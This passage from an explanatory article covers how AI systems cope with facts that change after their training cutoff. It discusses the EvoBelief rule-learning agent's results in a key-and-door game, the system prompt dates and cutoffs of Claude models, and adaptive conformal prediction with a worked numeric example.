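which means that if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, then $Y$ should happen. In one illustration, the model expects a compound to stay stable up to 120 °C, but the compound decomposes at 100 °C. The mismatch prompts the system to propose explanations, such as the temperature, the heating time or the vessel.

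The agent can't use a proposed rule in its plans until the rule has enough support from separate episodes, objects and tests. The event that suggested the rule doesn't count as support. The system may run an experiment if the result could change a decision, and it decides beforehand which results would count for or against the rule. If counterexamples appear later, the system narrows or suspends the rule, and it retires the rule if repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

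Wang and colleagues tested this in a simple computer game with a locked door and three keys. The blue key opened the door for 20 episodes, and then, without notice, only the green key did. The red key matched the door but never worked. Two versions of the game also broke ordinary expectations. In the "closed door" version, the agent could lift a box only if the door was shut and its hands were empty. In the "two-step door" version, it had to unlock the door and then open it with empty hands. The table shows the success of agents using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

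| Version of the game | No learned rules, before and after the switch | EvoBelief, before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Closed door | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
| Two-step door | 2%, 0% | 78%, 82% |
| Control with fewer surprises | 48%, 50% | 83%, 78% |

The agent without learned rules did about equally well before and after the switch, since it had never learned which key worked. EvoBelief had learned that the blue key worked. When that key failed, the system retired the rule, experimented again and adopted a new one. In the closed-door version, EvoBelief succeeded less often before the switch because it used the early episodes for experiments. A version of EvoBelief that ran no experiments did no better than the agent without rules.

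Wang and colleagues used the closed-door and two-step games during development, so those results may overstate the system's performance. On three new random set-ups, it solved 69.6% of episodes with learned rules and 1.3% without them. When the researchers also shuffled the names of colours and rooms, it solved 80.8% with the rules and 7.1% without, so it probably didn't rely on what the names usually mean.

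The method needs an action whose result contradicts the outdated belief. A coding agent gets one when it calls a function that no longer exists, but a chatbot that names the wrong pope usually gets no such signal. The fixed counts of supporting tests also suit settings where the same action always has the same result. If the right key worked only 80% of the time, a good rule could be downgraded by chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such settings need statistical tests, and that experiments outside a game can be expensive or irreversible and may need human approval.

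### Newer models

A newer model leaves less time for facts to change after its cutoff. The prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable cutoff is January 2026, no longer includes the sentence about President Trump. Willison attributes the removal to that later cutoff.

The gap between a model's stated cutoff and the date of its prompt can be short. Anthropic dated the Opus 5 prompt 24 July 2026, less than two months after the model's stated cutoff. If offices change hands every two years on average, about 93% of the officeholders the model learned would still be in office on that day. The Haiku 3 prompt came about eleven months after that model's cutoff, so the figure would be 63%. These calculations assume that each model learned everything up to its stated cutoff, which the work on effective cutoffs makes doubtful.

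The benefit also shrinks over time. A year after the date of its prompt, Opus 5 would get 56% of those names right. And updates from a developer won't teach a model the definitions in a private contract.

### Widening the answer after mistakes

A system can adjust to change without any model of what changed if the right answers become known soon after the model gives its own. *Conformal prediction* methods give a set of possible answers instead of one. An operator takes past questions with known answers and scores how poorly each right answer fitted the model's prediction. For a target of 90%, the operator finds the cutoff that 90% of those scores do not exceed, and the set for a new question includes every answer that scores no higher. The set will contain the right answer about 90% of the time if the old and new questions are exchangeable. This means that shuffling their order would make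 no statistical difference, which stops being true when the world changes.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the condition by adjusting the sets after each result:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, such as 0.1, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the right answer fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. A lower value of the current setting, $\alpha_t$, gives a larger set. The step size $\gamma$ controls how fast the method reacts.

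Suppose a model answers one question a day, someone supplies the right answer every evening, and $\gamma$ is 0.05.

| Day | Setting | Share of past right answers the set must cover | Result | Setting for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Right answer inside the set | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | Outside | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | Outside | 0.015 |

On the fourth day, the set must cover 98.5% of past right answers. A miss moves the setting nine times as far as a hit, in the opposite direction, so the two balance when one answer in ten is a miss. If misses continue, the setting drops below zero and the set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss.

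This is why the method comes with a guarantee that holds however the world changes. After $T$ questions, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. With a target of 10%, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the set sizes vary more from one question to the next.

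They tested the method on daily forecasts of how much stock prices would move. A version with a fixed setting missed far more often than intended in turbulent periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed close to its target for all 12 stocks. Stock prices suit the method because the right answer is known the next day. Chatbot users rarely report the right answer, and without that report the method can't widen the next set after an error.

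The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one. If 100 of 1,000 facts have changed, a system can get all 100 wrong and the other 900 right and still meet a 10% target exactly. An operator could run a separate copy of the method for officeholders, so that correct answers about stable facts don't offset the errors. The guarantee would then hold on average over officeholders, but the prediction sets would be larger even for those who had stayed in office.

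Larger sets also add answers in the order the model ranks them. If the outdated model ranks Leo XIV second, a slightly larger set will include him, but if it ranks him behind fifty other cardinals, any set that includes him will be too long to be useful.
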